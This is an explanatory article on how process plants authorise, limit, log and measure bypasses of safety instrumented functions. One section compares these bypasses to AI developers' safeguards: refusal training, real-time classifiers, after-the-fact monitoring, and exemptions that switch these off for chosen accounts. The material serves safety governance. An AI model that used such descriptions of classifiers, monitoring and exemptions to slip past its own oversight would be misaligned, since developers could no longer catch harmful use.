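# Counting bypassed safety functions and AI safeguard exemptions as a risk indicator

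## What does it mean to bypass a safety function, and why is it allowed?

Process plants, such as oil refineries and chemical works, have safety equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, like a valve that cuts off a feed when the pressure gets too high. Bypassing this equipment means disabling it on purpose, normally for a limited time and often while the plant keeps running. Plants do this routinely, and well-run ones record what is disabled and for how long, and use the totals as an indicator of risk. AI developers also disable protections on purpose for chosen users, which raises the question of whether they could keep a similar record.

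*Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS* (Goteti, 2017), a set of slides from the equipment maker Honeywell, uses the example of a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and is rated for 5 bar. If the pressure passes 3.75 bar, a pressure transmitter signals a logic controller, which closes a valve on the inlet line. Engineers call this automatic shut-off a high-pressure trip. To test the transmitter, a technician has to feed it a pressure above 3.75 bar and check the response. With the trip in service, the test would close the valve and stop production, so the technician first sets a bypass, which lets the controller receive the signal without acting on it. Until the technician removes the bypass, a real surge in pressure would not close the inlet valve either. The remaining protection is a relief valve, which opens at 4 bar and vents the vessel to a flare.

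### Safety functions, demands and failures

A safety function is an action that brings a process to a safe state, or keeps it there, when something goes wrong. This is close to the definition in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), which reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety equipment in process plants. The definition ties each safety function to a specific hazardous event. The trip and the relief valve both perform safety functions against the same event, vessel rupture. The trip is also a safety instrumented function, because a sensor, a logic controller and a "final element" such as a valve carry it out automatically.

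The standard's second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), sets requirements for every part of that chain, from sensor to final element. Bypassing any one part disables the whole function unless the designers have included spares. For example, some functions have three sensors but need only two, so taking one out of service leaves the function working with less redundancy.

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function is needed. Here it would be a failure of the ordinary pressure control, in which a control valve sticks open and the pressure climbs. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that when a function of this sort has failed, a hazard arises only if the process or its control system fails as well. The same is true of a bypassed function, so a plant can run for months with a trip off and look no different.

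A safety function can also fail even when nobody has switched it off. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a function does not work when it is needed. Goteti puts it at about 0.044 for this trip, or roughly one demand in twenty-three. Nearly all of that comes from the shut-off valve, which may have jammed since its last test. The transmitter contributes only 0.00044.

In Goteti's example, the relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred. If the trip and the valve fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.044 × 0.01, or 0.00044, so together they reduce the risk by a factor of 2,272. The pressure control fails once in ten years, and each failure would seriously injure one person if nothing stopped it. The plant's limit is one such injury in 10,000 years, which requires a reduction by a factor of 1,000, so the pair is sufficient. Goteti then supposes that the transmitter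 breaks. The trip's probability of failure on demand becomes 1, the factor drops to 100, and the expected rate of injury rises to one in 1,000 years, ten times the plant's limit. Bypassing the trip has the same effect on the calculation as this breakdown, for as long as the bypass lasts.

### Bypass, override, inhibit, suppression

Engineers have many words for bypassing a safety function and use them loosely. In *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, Elliott lists inhibits, suppressions, forcing, impairments and bridging as other names for bypasses. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* has a single entry for bypass, override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting, covering any action or facility that prevents all or part of a safety system from working.

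Some writers do distinguish between these terms. In Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override*, a bypass stops the controller from taking the protective action, though the reading may still be visible, while an override typically forces a device or a logic state to a preset value whatever the process is doing. "Inhibit" often means blocking a signal, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a bypass as a device "to inhibit, deliberately but temporarily" the working of a circuit or system, so the terms overlap. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2021), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), uses "suppression" for alarms. If a plant relies on an operator to hear an alarm and close a valve, the alarm is part of a safety function, and suppressing it can matter as much as disabling a trip. These differences matter to whoever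 designs the circuit, but they make little difference to the protection of the vessel, so "bypass" can refer to all of them here.

The definitions also differ on whether a bypass must be approved, which matters more for a count. Electropedia's *maintenance bypass* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, covers only an "approved action or device". The IAEA's definition requires only that the disabling be deliberate and temporary. If a fitter clips a wire across a relay without permission, meaning to remove it later, that is a bypass only under the IAEA's definition, yet this is surely the kind of bypass a plant manager would most want to know about.

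### Why plants allow it

Bypassing a safety function is easiest to justify during testing. A jammed valve or dead sensor goes unnoticed while the pressure is normal, so plants run proof tests to find these hidden faults. If bypasses were forbidden, a plant would have to shut down for each test that might set off a trip, or test less often.

Goteti's figure for the transmitter assumes a proof test every two years, so a hidden fault goes undiscovered for one year on average. If nobody tested the transmitter for twenty years, that average would be ten years, and the transmitter's average probability of failure on demand would rise about tenfold, from 0.00044 to 0.0044. Taking the trip out of service for a four-hour test every two years adds about 0.0002 to the average probability of failure, because four hours is about that fraction of two years. The plant loses a little protection at a planned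 time, while people are watching, but avoids a larger loss that would go unnoticed. Similar reasoning applies to repair, because a technician often cannot fix a sensor without disconnecting it.

Start-up is a different case. AIChE gives the example of a trip that stops a pump when flow is low. A pump at rest has no flow, so the trip would keep it from starting. Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes how the TOTAL refinery at Port Arthur handles the general problem with what it calls a permissive bypass. When a trip has already operated and is holding equipment shut, the bypass lets the readings move to the values at which operators can reset the trip. The operators must then remove the bypass immediately.

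A faulty instrument is another reason for a bypass. A transmitter that reads too high will shut down a healthy plant, which engineers call a spurious trip, so operators may bypass the trip until someone repairs the transmitter. This reason deserves more suspicion than the others, because a false high reading looks the same on the screen as a true one. In Deshpande's example, gasoline is routed to the wrong tank and the level rises. An automatic function should close the filling valve; if it does not, the tank overflows, the gasoline catches fire and a worker dies. An operator who thinks the level instrument is broken must first confirm, from other signs, that the instrument is at fault and the tank is not filling up. While the function is off, the operator must use compensating measures, such as comparing the change in level with the flow rate and checking that the delivery will fit in the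 remaining space. Under the refinery's procedure, operators may not bypass a function if the cause of an upset is unknown.

The clauses of IEC 61511 that Elliott quotes allow a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough.

Some reasons for bypassing a safety function carry more risk than others, but the same label can cover both. The IAEA uses "operational bypass" for disabling a protective action that is not necessary in the plant's current mode of operation, so the plant loses no protection that it needs at the time. Deshpande uses the term for a bypass that keeps the plant running after someone has confirmed an instrument fault, when the hazard is fully present and the automatic protection against it is gone. A tally that counted both as "operational" would hide this difference in risk.

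### Counting demands and counting bypasses

Plants also count demands, which are the occasions when the plant needed its protection. This is easy to confuse with counting bypasses, which shows how often the protection was absent, whether or not it was needed.

Suppose that over one year the trip on one vessel closes its valve six times and is never bypassed, while the trip on a second vessel never operates but is bypassed for 900 hours. The first vessel has poor pressure control, but its protection worked every time. The second may have excellent pressure control, but it went without its trip for a tenth of the year, and its clean record is weak evidence of what would have happened if the control valve had stuck. Trip counts and bypass hours therefore can't be substituted for each other. A bypass contributes to an accident only if the trip is needed while the bypass is in place.

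The standard guidance, *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), separates demands from bypasses. It lists demands among the challenges to safety systems, which Keim, in testimony for the American Petroleum Institute, described as events that moved toward harm but stopped short of it. Bypasses come under weaknesses of management, where the examples include "Bypasses left on" and an upset that occurs while an interlock is in bypass. CCPS also suggests measuring the share of production time during which safety-critical equipment is in a failed state. Bypass hours, the total time that all safety functions spend bypassed, are a similar measure, but the CCPS measure covers faults found through inspection or breakdown, not deliberate disabling.

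Bypasses can also distort the count of demands. The simplest way to count demands is to count trips, but a bypassed trip will not activate, so a plant that bypassed every trip would record no demands. For mechanical shutdown systems, CCPS avoids this problem by counting every valid signal, whether or not the device responds.

Bypass counts are leading indicators. The Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011) describes these as signs of how adequate an organisation's risk controls are before a problem occurs; lagging indicators show how the controls performed after a problem has occurred. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, calls this distinction "rather more problematic" than the one between personal and process safety. Goteti, for instance, treats the closing of the vessel's inlet valve as both a leading indicator of releases and a lagging indicator of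 lost production.

### The counterpart in AI

AI developers also use safeguards, which are measures that prevent or detect harmful use or behaviour of an AI model. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, it described several safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A classifier, which is a separate AI system, checks users' messages and the model's replies in real time and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The developer also monitors past exchanges for signs that someone has got round the other safeguards. This monitoring does not stop the first harmful answer, but it lets the developer find the account behind it and fix the gap.

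The classifier is the AI safeguard most like a high-pressure trip, since both measure something and stop the process when it passes a threshold. Classifiers can also trip spuriously, and Anthropic concedes that its measures may occasionally affect legitimate queries. A biologist who works on toxins will presumably have this problem more often than most people, and so has a good reason to ask for an exemption.

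An exemption is a decision or setting that removes or loosens a safeguard for particular users, accounts or traffic. Developers grant exemptions to some customers, to outside researchers and to their own staff. A developer can exempt an account from a classifier by changing a setting, much like the technician's bypass, so that requests the classifier would have blocked go through. Refusal training can't be turned off with a setting because its effects are spread through the model, so the straightforward way to exempt a user is to supply a different version of the model with weaker refusals. A user who is exempted from monitoring gets the same answers, but nobody examines them afterwards.

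An AI developer could count the accounts with a classifier turned off and the hours for which it was off, much as a plant counts its bypasses. It is harder to judge how much one exemption matters, because it may cover a single researcher or a company that sends millions of requests a day. A plant also has a list of its safety functions, so it can calculate what fraction of them is off at any moment. An AI developer would first have to decide what belongs on such a list.

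## How does a plant authorise, limit and end a bypass?

In Deshpande's example, an automatic function closes the filling valve on a gasoline tank before the tank can overflow. Suppose the tank's level transmitter fails on a Friday evening and reads too high, so the function keeps the valve shut. A delivery is waiting and nobody can repair the transmitter before Monday, so the operators want to bypass the function and fill the tank over the weekend.

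IEC 61511 sets most of the rules a plant must follow for a bypass. *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) explains that the second edition, from 2016, turned many of the first edition's recommendations into requirements. The second edition is still current, and the set of standards that IEC put on sale in February 2026 contains its text with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). Some clause numbers changed between editions, so a procedure written to the older text can cite the wrong clause. For example, the rule on failed communication links was clause 11.7.3.1 in the 2004 American version and is now 11.7.4.1.

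### Request and approval

Operators first need an acceptable reason for a bypass. Repairing an instrument that they have confirmed is faulty is a routine one. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to the American committee on the standard since 1994, contrasts this with bypassing a function because the plant is about to trip. He calls that "a horrible thing to do", and it would leave the function off just when it is needed.

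Clause 16.2.4 requires a hazard analysis before a plant may run with a device in bypass, but it does not explicitly require a new analysis for each bypass. The Port Arthur refinery requires a risk assessment before every planned test and every bypass for an instrument fault. It makes an exception for start-up, when the trip has already operated. Marszal would require a separate assessment only if the bypass will last longer than the repair time the designers assumed, or if it is not for routine maintenance.

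The refinery's rule is stricter, but it works only if operators can find the information they need on a Friday night. Deshpande notes that at many plants this information exists only in the reports of the original hazard studies. Port Arthur therefore built a database that lists the hazard, the other protections and the compensating measures for each safety function. The refinery collected the measures from experienced operators and checked them with the operators' supervisors. For the gasoline tank, the other protection is a high-level alarm that prompts an operator to stop the flow. The crew can check that this alarm works before bypassing the automatic shut-off.

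The next step is approval. In a later Kenexis podcast, Marszal recommends a procedure in which instrument engineers, operations staff and management may each have to approve the request before anyone sets the bypass. At Port Arthur, a shift or process supervisor signs to confirm that the compensating measures are in place. AIChE, the parent body of CCPS, warns that pressure to issue permits quickly can push approvers into a "seems OK to proceed" mindset. It also advises caution when the plant is unstable and recommends against combining a bypass with other non-routine process changes. *Temporary Interlock Bypass* (2018), a best-practice sheet, suggests choosing a day shift when the plant is stable and processing less hazardous chemicals. A plant can follow this advice for a planned test, but not when a transmitter fails on a Friday evening.

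Clause 16.2.6 requires plants to train operators in how the bypass switches work and when they may use them. The training must also cover the manual shutdown switches, which the operators may need if the substitute protection fails.

### The substitute protection

Clause 11.8.5 requires compensating measures whenever a safety system is in bypass for repair or testing. Under the standard's definition, which Instrumentation Tools quotes, these measures must be planned and documented. The best measure is another device that does the same job as the bypassed one, such as a spare level transmitter. Clause 11.7.2.2 favours this approach because it requires designers to minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present.

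If no spare device is available, a person has to take over from the bypassed function. Marszal's form for an "alternate protection plan" covers the measurement to watch, the value at which to act, who watches, who acts and exactly what they do. If the automatic function trips when a tank is 90 per cent full, a person might have to stop the filling at 70 per cent. An outside operator on overtime could read a gauge at the tank and call the control room to close the valve.

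The hardest question on the form is whether the person can act in time. Engineers call the interval between the start of an upset and the accident the "process safety time". If a sensor has failed and nobody can notice the rising level and stop the flow within that interval, Marszal advises letting the plant shut down. He is less categorical about a faulty valve, because the plant may have no better option. Marszal also rejects plans that only ask the control-room operator to watch the level more closely, because that operator already has other work.

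Instruments used for compensating measures can fail too. AIChE recommends regular maintenance for those that a plant has chosen in advance. If the crew picks an instrument at the last minute, they should inspect it before setting the bypass. According to Grone, clause 16.2.9 requires plants to monitor failures of this equipment.

Even a good bypass plan relies on people's attention in place of a machine. SAFTENG's *Bypassing safety critical valves*, a practitioner's commentary on a plant that built a line around an emergency shutdown valve, concludes that such an arrangement weakens the protection and is acceptable only for a specified period.

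### How long a bypass may last

Clause 11.8.4 requires plants to define a maximum time in bypass but gives no number. Marszal takes the limit from the calculation of the function's probability of failure on demand. Designers enter a repair time in that calculation, often 72 hours, and if the repair takes longer, the calculation no longer describes the plant. According to Marszal, engineers settled on 72 hours so that an instrument that fails at 5.30 p.m. on a Friday can be left until Monday's day shift. For a bypass during a test, the limit is the test duration used in the same calculation.

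Bridges (2022), in *Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed*, derives the time limit from the function's reliability target instead. Bridges treats the probability of failure on demand as an estimate to the nearest power of ten. A function rated at 0.01 therefore keeps its rating until the true figure passes about 0.03, roughly halfway to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, which leaves a margin of 0.02. As with the four-hour test of the pressure trip, the fraction of time in bypass adds almost directly to the average probability of failure, so the function can spend 0.02 of a year, or 7.3 days, in bypass. The same method allows 73 days for a function rated at 0.1 and 0.73 days, or about 17.5 hours, for one rated at 0.001. Bridges assumes at most one demand a year and no substitute protection.

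These methods can disagree sharply. A 72-hour bypass is well within Bridges's limit for a function rated at 0.01, but it is four times the limit for one rated at 0.001. Much of the gap arises because the methods average over different periods. If a transmitter breaks down once in thirty years and the plant bypasses it for 72 hours, the function is off for about 0.0003 of that time, but for 0.008 of the year in which the breakdown happens. Marszal's approach makes sense for designing a plant. Bridges's seems the better guide for a supervisor deciding whether to approve a bypass, because it shows how much protection the plant is losing that year. It also implies that all of a function's bypasses in a year count towards one limit.

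Port Arthur limits every bypass to 60 hours, or five shifts, whatever the function. That is well within Bridges's limit of 7.3 days for the tank's function, which Bridges would rate at 0.01. But a bypass that starts at 5:30 pm on Friday would reach the 60-hour limit at 5:30 am on Monday, probably before the day shift has started the repair.

### Keys, caps and timers

Clause 11.7.2.3 requires plants to protect bypass switches against unauthorised use, for example with key locks or passwords. The most direct method is to wire a locked switch for each sensor straight into the safety controller. A Kenexis note on bypass design calls this costly and tedious, since every sensor needs its own switch and the right key. Elliott, whose employer sells bypass software, adds that people can turn the wrong switch and that switches leave a poor record for auditors.

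Many plants let operators set bypasses from the control-room screen but also have a master key switch labelled "Bypass Enable". With the key in its normal position, the safety controller ignores every bypass request, so a faulty message from the control system cannot disable a safety function. Kenexis explains that if the link between the control system and the safety controller breaks while bypasses are active, operators can remove them all by turning the key back. Leaving the key in the enable position removes this protection.

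Rockwell Automation's *Maintenance Override Programming* (2008) adds a confirmation step, based on rules from the certification body TÜV. The operator requests an override, and the safety controller returns an acknowledgement specific to that signal. The operator then has about 30 seconds to confirm that the two match, or the controller cancels the request.

The TÜV rules also allow only one override at a time within a group of devices that serve the same safety function. For example, an operator may override one of three gas detectors in an area, but not a second. This prevents many concurrent bypasses, meaning bypasses of two or more protections against the same hazard at once. The manual for ABB's Safeguard system, *Operator Messages*, describes a simpler limit, a setting for the maximum number of simultaneous overrides in the whole system. Another setting can forbid "block" commands altogether.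 A system-wide cap limits how many substitutes the crew has to manage at once, but it doesn't distinguish five overrides on one tank from five on unrelated tanks.

Neither limit covers protection outside the controller. If a fitter has closed an isolation valve beneath a relief valve, the controller has no record of it. This is presumably why Port Arthur's form includes a question on whether the bypass leaves equipment without relief protection. IEC 61511 makes caps optional. A note to clause 11.7.2.3 suggests that plants consider limiting the number of active bypasses and enforcing time limits.

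Automatic time limits work well at start-up. AIChE recommends a timer that returns the bypassed function to service after a set period. For a pump's low-flow trip, Marszal describes a timer that stops the pump if the flow has not reached its normal rate in time.

A timer is more awkward during a repair. On Monday morning the tank's transmitter would still be reading too high, so an expiring bypass would close the valve in the middle of a delivery. That would be safe, but operators who expect it may ask for a longer limit from the start. The software Elliott describes can instead prevent anyone from removing a bypass while the process is in a potential trip condition. Marszal favours a milder measure, emailing a list of people when a bypass has passed its limit.

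Someone with access to the controller's programming software can evade most of these controls by "forcing" a value, such as fixing the level reading at 50 per cent whatever the transmitter sends. Marszal reads clause 11.8.6 as allowing forcing only for maintenance, under a written procedure and with restricted access, and as requiring the plant to announce it or set off an alarm. Rockwell Automation is stricter and tells engineers never to use its programming tool for overrides on a live plant.

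### Keeping the bypass visible

Sixty hours span five shifts, so most of the people working during the bypass did not set it. Clause 16.2.7 requires an indication for every bypass, and clause 11.7.3.2 requires plants to install bypasses so that alarms and manual shutdown still work. The tank's high-level alarm should therefore still sound, even though the valve won't close automatically.

Some plants repeat the bypass alarm at every shift change so that the incoming crew does not have to search for it among hundreds of old alarms. Rockwell Automation recommends a program that regularly compares the overrides requested by the control system with those active in the safety controller. Without this check, someone could cancel an override with the programming tool, and the indication would vanish from the operators' screen.

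At Port Arthur, the control-room operator, the shift supervisor and the outside operator could each hold a paper form showing a different status for the same bypass, so the refinery moved to an electronic form. Its procedure also requires staff to record each bypass in the supervisor's report and the shift turnover books, and to tell the next shift about it. Some sites remove all overrides at the end of each shift, so the next crew has to decide whether to set them again. However, a single bypass that lasts a weekend may then appear in the log as five separate bypasses.

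### Removal and testing

On Monday the technician replaces the transmitter. Clause 16.2.2 requires a procedure for revalidating the system after a fault. With the bypass still on, the technician can feed the new transmitter a test signal and confirm that the controller registers a high level. The operator then checks that the real level is below the trip point, removes the bypass and makes sure the indication has cleared. Clause 16.2.3 requires plants to tell operators in advance what they must do before removing a bypass.

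In the system that Marszal recommends, a bypass stays on the active list until someone closes its record, so forgotten paperwork remains visible. But a technician can close the record and still leave a wire or a forced value in place, so the plant also has to check the equipment.

### When a temporary bypass becomes permanent

Suppose instead that the replacement transmitter will take three weeks to arrive. After 60 hours, a shift supervisor or superintendent at Port Arthur can authorise "extended use", based on an assessment of the added risk. When that period ends, the refinery must adopt a "long term strategy" of temporary measures or modifications that give protection equivalent to the original function. The extension is the weak point, because the supervisor who approved the first 60 hours can also approve more, and the form has only a blank for the number of hours and a space for the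 justification.

Each extension can look small, but three consecutive 60-hour periods come to 180 hours, which is more than Bridges's yearly allowance of 7.3 days (about 175 hours) for this function. The next extension is also easier to approve when nothing has gone wrong so far, though that shouldn't count for much when the refinery expects gasoline to go to the wrong tank only once in ten years. SAFTENG's commentary warns that anyone who has dealt with "temporary changes" knows how they become permanent mistakes.

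Plants usually guard against this through management of change, their formal procedure for reviewing and approving modifications. Clause 5.2.6.2.4 requires it for changes to the safety system other than like-for-like replacement. Specialists differ on whether a bypass counts as such a change from the start. Marszal and *Temporary Interlock Bypass* say it does, while Port Arthur uses management of change only for the long-term strategy. AIChE says a plant can use a bypass permit, a pre-authorised procedure or a temporary management of change.

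The disagreement is partly about paperwork, since a plant can design its bypass permit to meet management-of-change requirements. A four-hour test under a prepared procedure hardly needs a new design review. But once a bypass outlasts the repair time assumed in the risk calculation, the plant is running with less protection than its designers intended. Someone with authority over the design should then decide whether to modify the plant or shut it down.

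### The bypass log

Clause 16.2.7 requires plants to record the status of all bypasses in a log. The minimum contents listed in the TÜV rules are the start and end times, the person who activated the override and the name of the signal. These are enough to add up the hours, but not to distinguish a routine test from a week of filling a tank without its shut-off. Port Arthur's form also covers the reason, the compensating measures and the renewals. It has spaces for the date and time of installation and of each renewal, but none marked for removal. Without a removal time, nobody can work out how long the bypass lasted.

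A log that combines the two and fills this gap would contain the following fields.

| Field | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Bypass number and device name | Identifying the bypass and linking its renewals |
| Safety function and hazard | Finding concurrent bypasses against the same hazard |
| Remaining redundancy | Separating a lost function from a weakened one |
| Type, reason and work order | Separating tests, repairs and start-ups |
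| Method: screen, key switch, wire or forced value | Knowing where to check that the bypass is gone |
| Requester, approvers and installer | Tracing who accepted the risk |
| Actual start, authorised end and actual end | Calculating duration and overruns |
| Compensating measure and person responsible | Checking that substitute protection was in place |
| Each extension, with its approver and justification | Spotting temporary bypasses that are becoming permanent |
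| Test result on return to service | Confirming that the function works again |
| Management-of-change reference | Following up long bypasses |

A bypass's start and end times should come from the controller where possible, because a permit shows when someone was allowed to set the bypass, which may not be when they did. Marszal suggests comparing the alarm log with the authorisations to find forced values without a matching permit. A wire clipped across a relay may appear in neither record, so someone also has to check inside the cabinets.

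## How are bypass counts and hours turned into a measure of risk?

At least six measures of how much protection a plant has switched off can be calculated from a bypass log, and they can make the same month look very different. Suppose a plant has 200 safety functions and the month has 30 days, or 720 hours. Technicians bypass five functions for four hours each to test them and two more for 72 hours each to repair instruments, finishing all of this work before the month ends. An eighth function has been off since the previous month under a 60-hour approval that has long expired, and it stays off all month. It protects a tank against the same hazard as one of the two functions under repair.

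| Measure | Definition | This month | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses in force | Number active at a chosen moment | 1, at midnight on the last day | Bypasses that start and end between readings |
| New bypasses | Number that staff set during the period | 7 | Duration, and bypasses that began earlier |
| Bypass hours | Time that safety functions spend bypassed, added up over all functions | 884 | Which functions were off, and whether they were off together |
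| Share of functions bypassed | Bypassed functions as a fraction of all functions, at one moment or on average | 0.5% at the end, 0.6% on average | Differences in importance between functions |
| Overdue bypasses | Number still active after their authorised end | 1 | Long bypasses that supervisors keep extending |
| Concurrent bypasses | Bypasses of two or more protections against the same hazard at the same time | 1 pair, for 72 hours | Protection that has failed without anyone knowing |

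Most of the new bypasses are tests, but tests account for only 20 of the 884 bypass hours. The expired bypass accounts for 720 hours and isn't counted among the new bypasses. A manager who looked only at new bypasses would conclude that the plant tests its equipment diligently and repairs it within three days.

Averages can also mislead. The mean time in bypass this month is 110 hours, although more than half of the bypasses lasted four hours. If technicians ran 20 more tests of four hours each, the mean would drop to 34 hours and the overdue share would drop from one in eight to one in 28. Both figures would improve even though the plant would have spent 80 more hours with a safety function off.

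Bypass hours depend less on recording habits than bypass counts do. A weekend repair adds nearly the same number of hours whether a site logs it as one bypass or as five, one per shift. A plant should total the hours for bypasses that only reduce a function's redundancy separately from the hours in which a whole function was off.

### Bypass measures in official guidance

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015) is the guidance that deals most directly with bypasses. The Centre is an industry-funded body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers. The guidance covers "safety critical elements", the barriers that a site considers critical to preventing or limiting an accident. Sites record a weekly count of temporary deviations, such as a failed pressure transmitter that stays out of service for more than a day, and a daily count of short-term deviations, including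 overrides and tests that last less than a day. The guidance also suggests tracking the percentage of bypasses each month that are overdue or extended, and the average number of days a bypass is in place over a rolling twelve months.

The IChemE Safety Centre sets no target for either count. It tells sites to watch the trend, to reduce both the number and the duration of deviations, and to look for repeats, because a function that repeatedly needs bypassing may have a deeper fault. It also lets sites report tests separately from other bypasses, which seems well worth doing because a rise in testing and a rise in unreliable instruments call for opposite responses.

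One of its rules could make a plant look safer than it is. If a temporary deviation turns out to need a permanent modification, it moves from the deviation count to a count of open management-of-change items. In the imagined plant, the eighth function would disappear from the bypass figures on the day someone opened a change request, even though the function was still off. Keeping the item in both counts until the plant has restored the protection would avoid this.

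CCPS treats bypasses as events, and its list of near misses includes bypasses left on, upsets during a bypass, and critical devices defeated without following the procedure. A plant can count only the cases it discovers, but CCPS has a calculation for a similar problem, changes that avoid the management-of-change procedure. Auditors look for these changes in work orders, control-system program changes and interviews, then calculate the percentage of all changes that went through the procedure. The same calculation would work for bypasses, although the result depends on how hard the auditors look. If they found five forced values without permits in a period with 45 authorised bypasses, the authorised share would be 90 per cent.

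*Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2006, includes no bypass measure. Its worked example is a chemical storage site with 160 bulk tanks. For instruments and alarms, the site tracks how many fail in use or on test, the percentage of tests done on schedule and the percentage of repairs done on schedule. A site could score perfectly on all three with several overfill trips in bypass, provided the repairs were not yet due. Unlike the IChemE guidance, HSG254 includes a "tolerance" for each leading indicator, beyond which deviations are referred to senior managers. The management team sets this level, not the person responsible for the activity.

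The American Petroleum Institute's (API) standard RP 754 sorts safety indicators into four tiers, from the most serious releases down to the performance of management systems. According to slides from API, companies must use indicators from the lower two tiers to conform, but they define these indicators themselves because plants differ too much for an industry benchmark. A company can therefore conform without counting bypasses. For oil and gas producers, IOGP's *Process safety* (2017) recommends leading and lagging indicators of the health of barriers against major incidents. Bypass measures fit this description.

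A plant must therefore find its own benchmark to judge whether 884 hours is too many. *Top Key Performance Indicators Measurable through Safety Instrumented Systems* (2020), a conference presentation, lists bypasses first among common inputs and describes such performance indicators as a way to show deviation from the design. The design is a sensible place to look for a benchmark because the engineers who calculated each function's reliability had to assume how often its parts would fail and how long repairs would take.

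### Comparing bypass hours with the design

Kenexis shows how to turn these assumptions into an allowance for bypass hours. In its example, a plant has 100 safety instruments, and staff use bypasses only to repair failed or failing ones. The designers assumed that each instrument fails once in 20 years and that a repair takes 72 hours. The plant should expect 100 ÷ 20 = 5 failures and 5 × 72 = 360 bypass hours a year.

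Kenexis gives three possible explanations for a higher actual total: instruments are failing more often than the designers assumed, repairs are taking longer, or people are using bypasses for illegitimate reasons. In each case, the plant no longer matches the calculation that justified its protection, and Kenexis holds management responsible for resolving the difference. Kenexis also argues that this comparison reveals poor equipment and maintenance problems much faster than a later review of test records.

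The log usually shows which explanation is right, though the total alone can't. Suppose the plant records 720 hours, twice its allowance. Ten repairs of 72 hours each would point to unreliable instruments, while five of 144 hours each would point to slow maintenance, perhaps for lack of spare parts. If the log has five repairs of 72 hours each and another 360 hours with no matching work order, a manager should ask why those functions were off.

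A fourth possible explanation for a modest excess is chance. If failures occur independently and average five a year, a plant will have eight or more in about 13 per cent of years, even if nothing is wrong. Eight repairs at 72 hours each would take 576 hours, which is 60 per cent over the allowance. Ten or more failures would happen in only about 3 per cent of years, so a doubling is much harder to attribute to chance. Small plants expect so few failures in a year that they have to compare several years at a time.

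The allowance should also be higher if a plant bypasses instruments to test them. Testing each of the 100 instruments for four hours every two years would add 200 hours a year and raise the allowance to 560. Without this adjustment, a plant that tested on schedule would seem to have a bypass problem, and it could reduce its bypass hours by testing less.

A total well below the allowance is also worth investigating. The instruments may be better than the designers assumed, but staff may also be missing faults or leaving bypasses out of the log. *Lead process safety metrics*, Gyenes's presentation of the IChemE guidance, advises managers to challenge "green" results and quotes Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The guidance itself urges caution about linking such measures to bonuses.

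A plant that meets its allowance exactly may still have a serious gap in its protection. The 360 hours average 3.6 hours per instrument. If a single instrument accounted for all 360, the plant-wide total would look normal while one function was off for 4 per cent of the year. To find out how much that matters, the plant has to convert the hours into a probability of failure for each function.

### From hours to a probability of failure

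Let f be the fraction of the year for which a function is bypassed, and PFD its probability of failure on demand when it is in service. A demand arrives during the bypass with probability f, and the function then certainly fails to act. With probability 1 − f, the demand arrives while the function is in service, and the function fails with probability PFD. Adding the two cases gives:

effective failure probability = f + (1 − f) × PFD

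A function with a PFD of 0.005 fails on one demand in 200 and so reduces the risk 200-fold. If it spends 72 hours of the year in bypass, f is 72 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.0082. The effective failure probability is then 0.0082 + 0.9918 × 0.005, or about 0.013. Three days in bypass therefore lower the function's risk reduction for the year from 200-fold to about 76-fold.

The same three days matter much less for a less reliable function and much more for a better one.

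| PFD in service | Risk reduction with no bypass | Risk reduction with 72 bypass hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10-fold | 9.3-fold |
| 0.005 | 200-fold | 76-fold |
| 0.001 | 1,000-fold | 109-fold |

A function bypassed for 72 hours a year would be absent for one demand in 122, so it could reduce the risk only 122-fold even if it never failed in service. Money spent on a highly reliable function is therefore largely wasted if the plant often bypasses it. For the same reason, Bridges sets shorter time limits for functions with higher reliability targets. A plant-wide total hides these differences between functions because it gives every hour equal weight.

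Compensating measures change the result considerably. Suppose an operator stands at the tank during the bypass and handles 90 per cent of demands. Only a tenth of demands during the bypass then go unanswered, so the first term falls from 0.0082 to 0.00082. The effective failure probability becomes about 0.0058, and the risk reduction recovers to about 173-fold, or about 110-fold if the operator handles only half of the demands. The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of how many demands the operator handles, and a plant would have to run drills to find out whether 90 per cent is realistic.

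These are averages over a year. During the 72 hours, a bypassed function with no substitute is certain to fail on demand, so its probability of failure is 200 times the usual one. With the operator in place, it is 20 times the usual one. The annual average helps show whether the plant as a whole meets its risk target, but a supervisor about to approve a bypass also needs the figure for those 72 hours.

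### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula applies only if the bypass disables the whole function, so a plant can't use it directly for one sensor out of three. It also counts repair time twice if the PFD already includes it, and designers usually do include it. For one failure in 20 years and 72 hours per repair, they would have allowed 3.6 hours a year, which adds about 0.0004 to the PFD. In a year with a 72-hour repair, removing the double count lowers the effective failure probability only slightly, from 0.0132 to 0.0128. It matters more over several decades, because if the plant's repairs match the design on average, the PFD already includes all of the repair time and there is nothing to add.

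The formula uses the fraction of time in bypass to estimate the fraction of demands that arrive during a bypass. This assumes that demands are no more common during a bypass than at other times, which is the assumption most likely to fail. The two fractions can differ widely, for example at start-up or when an operator mistakes a real upset for a faulty transmitter and bypasses the function.

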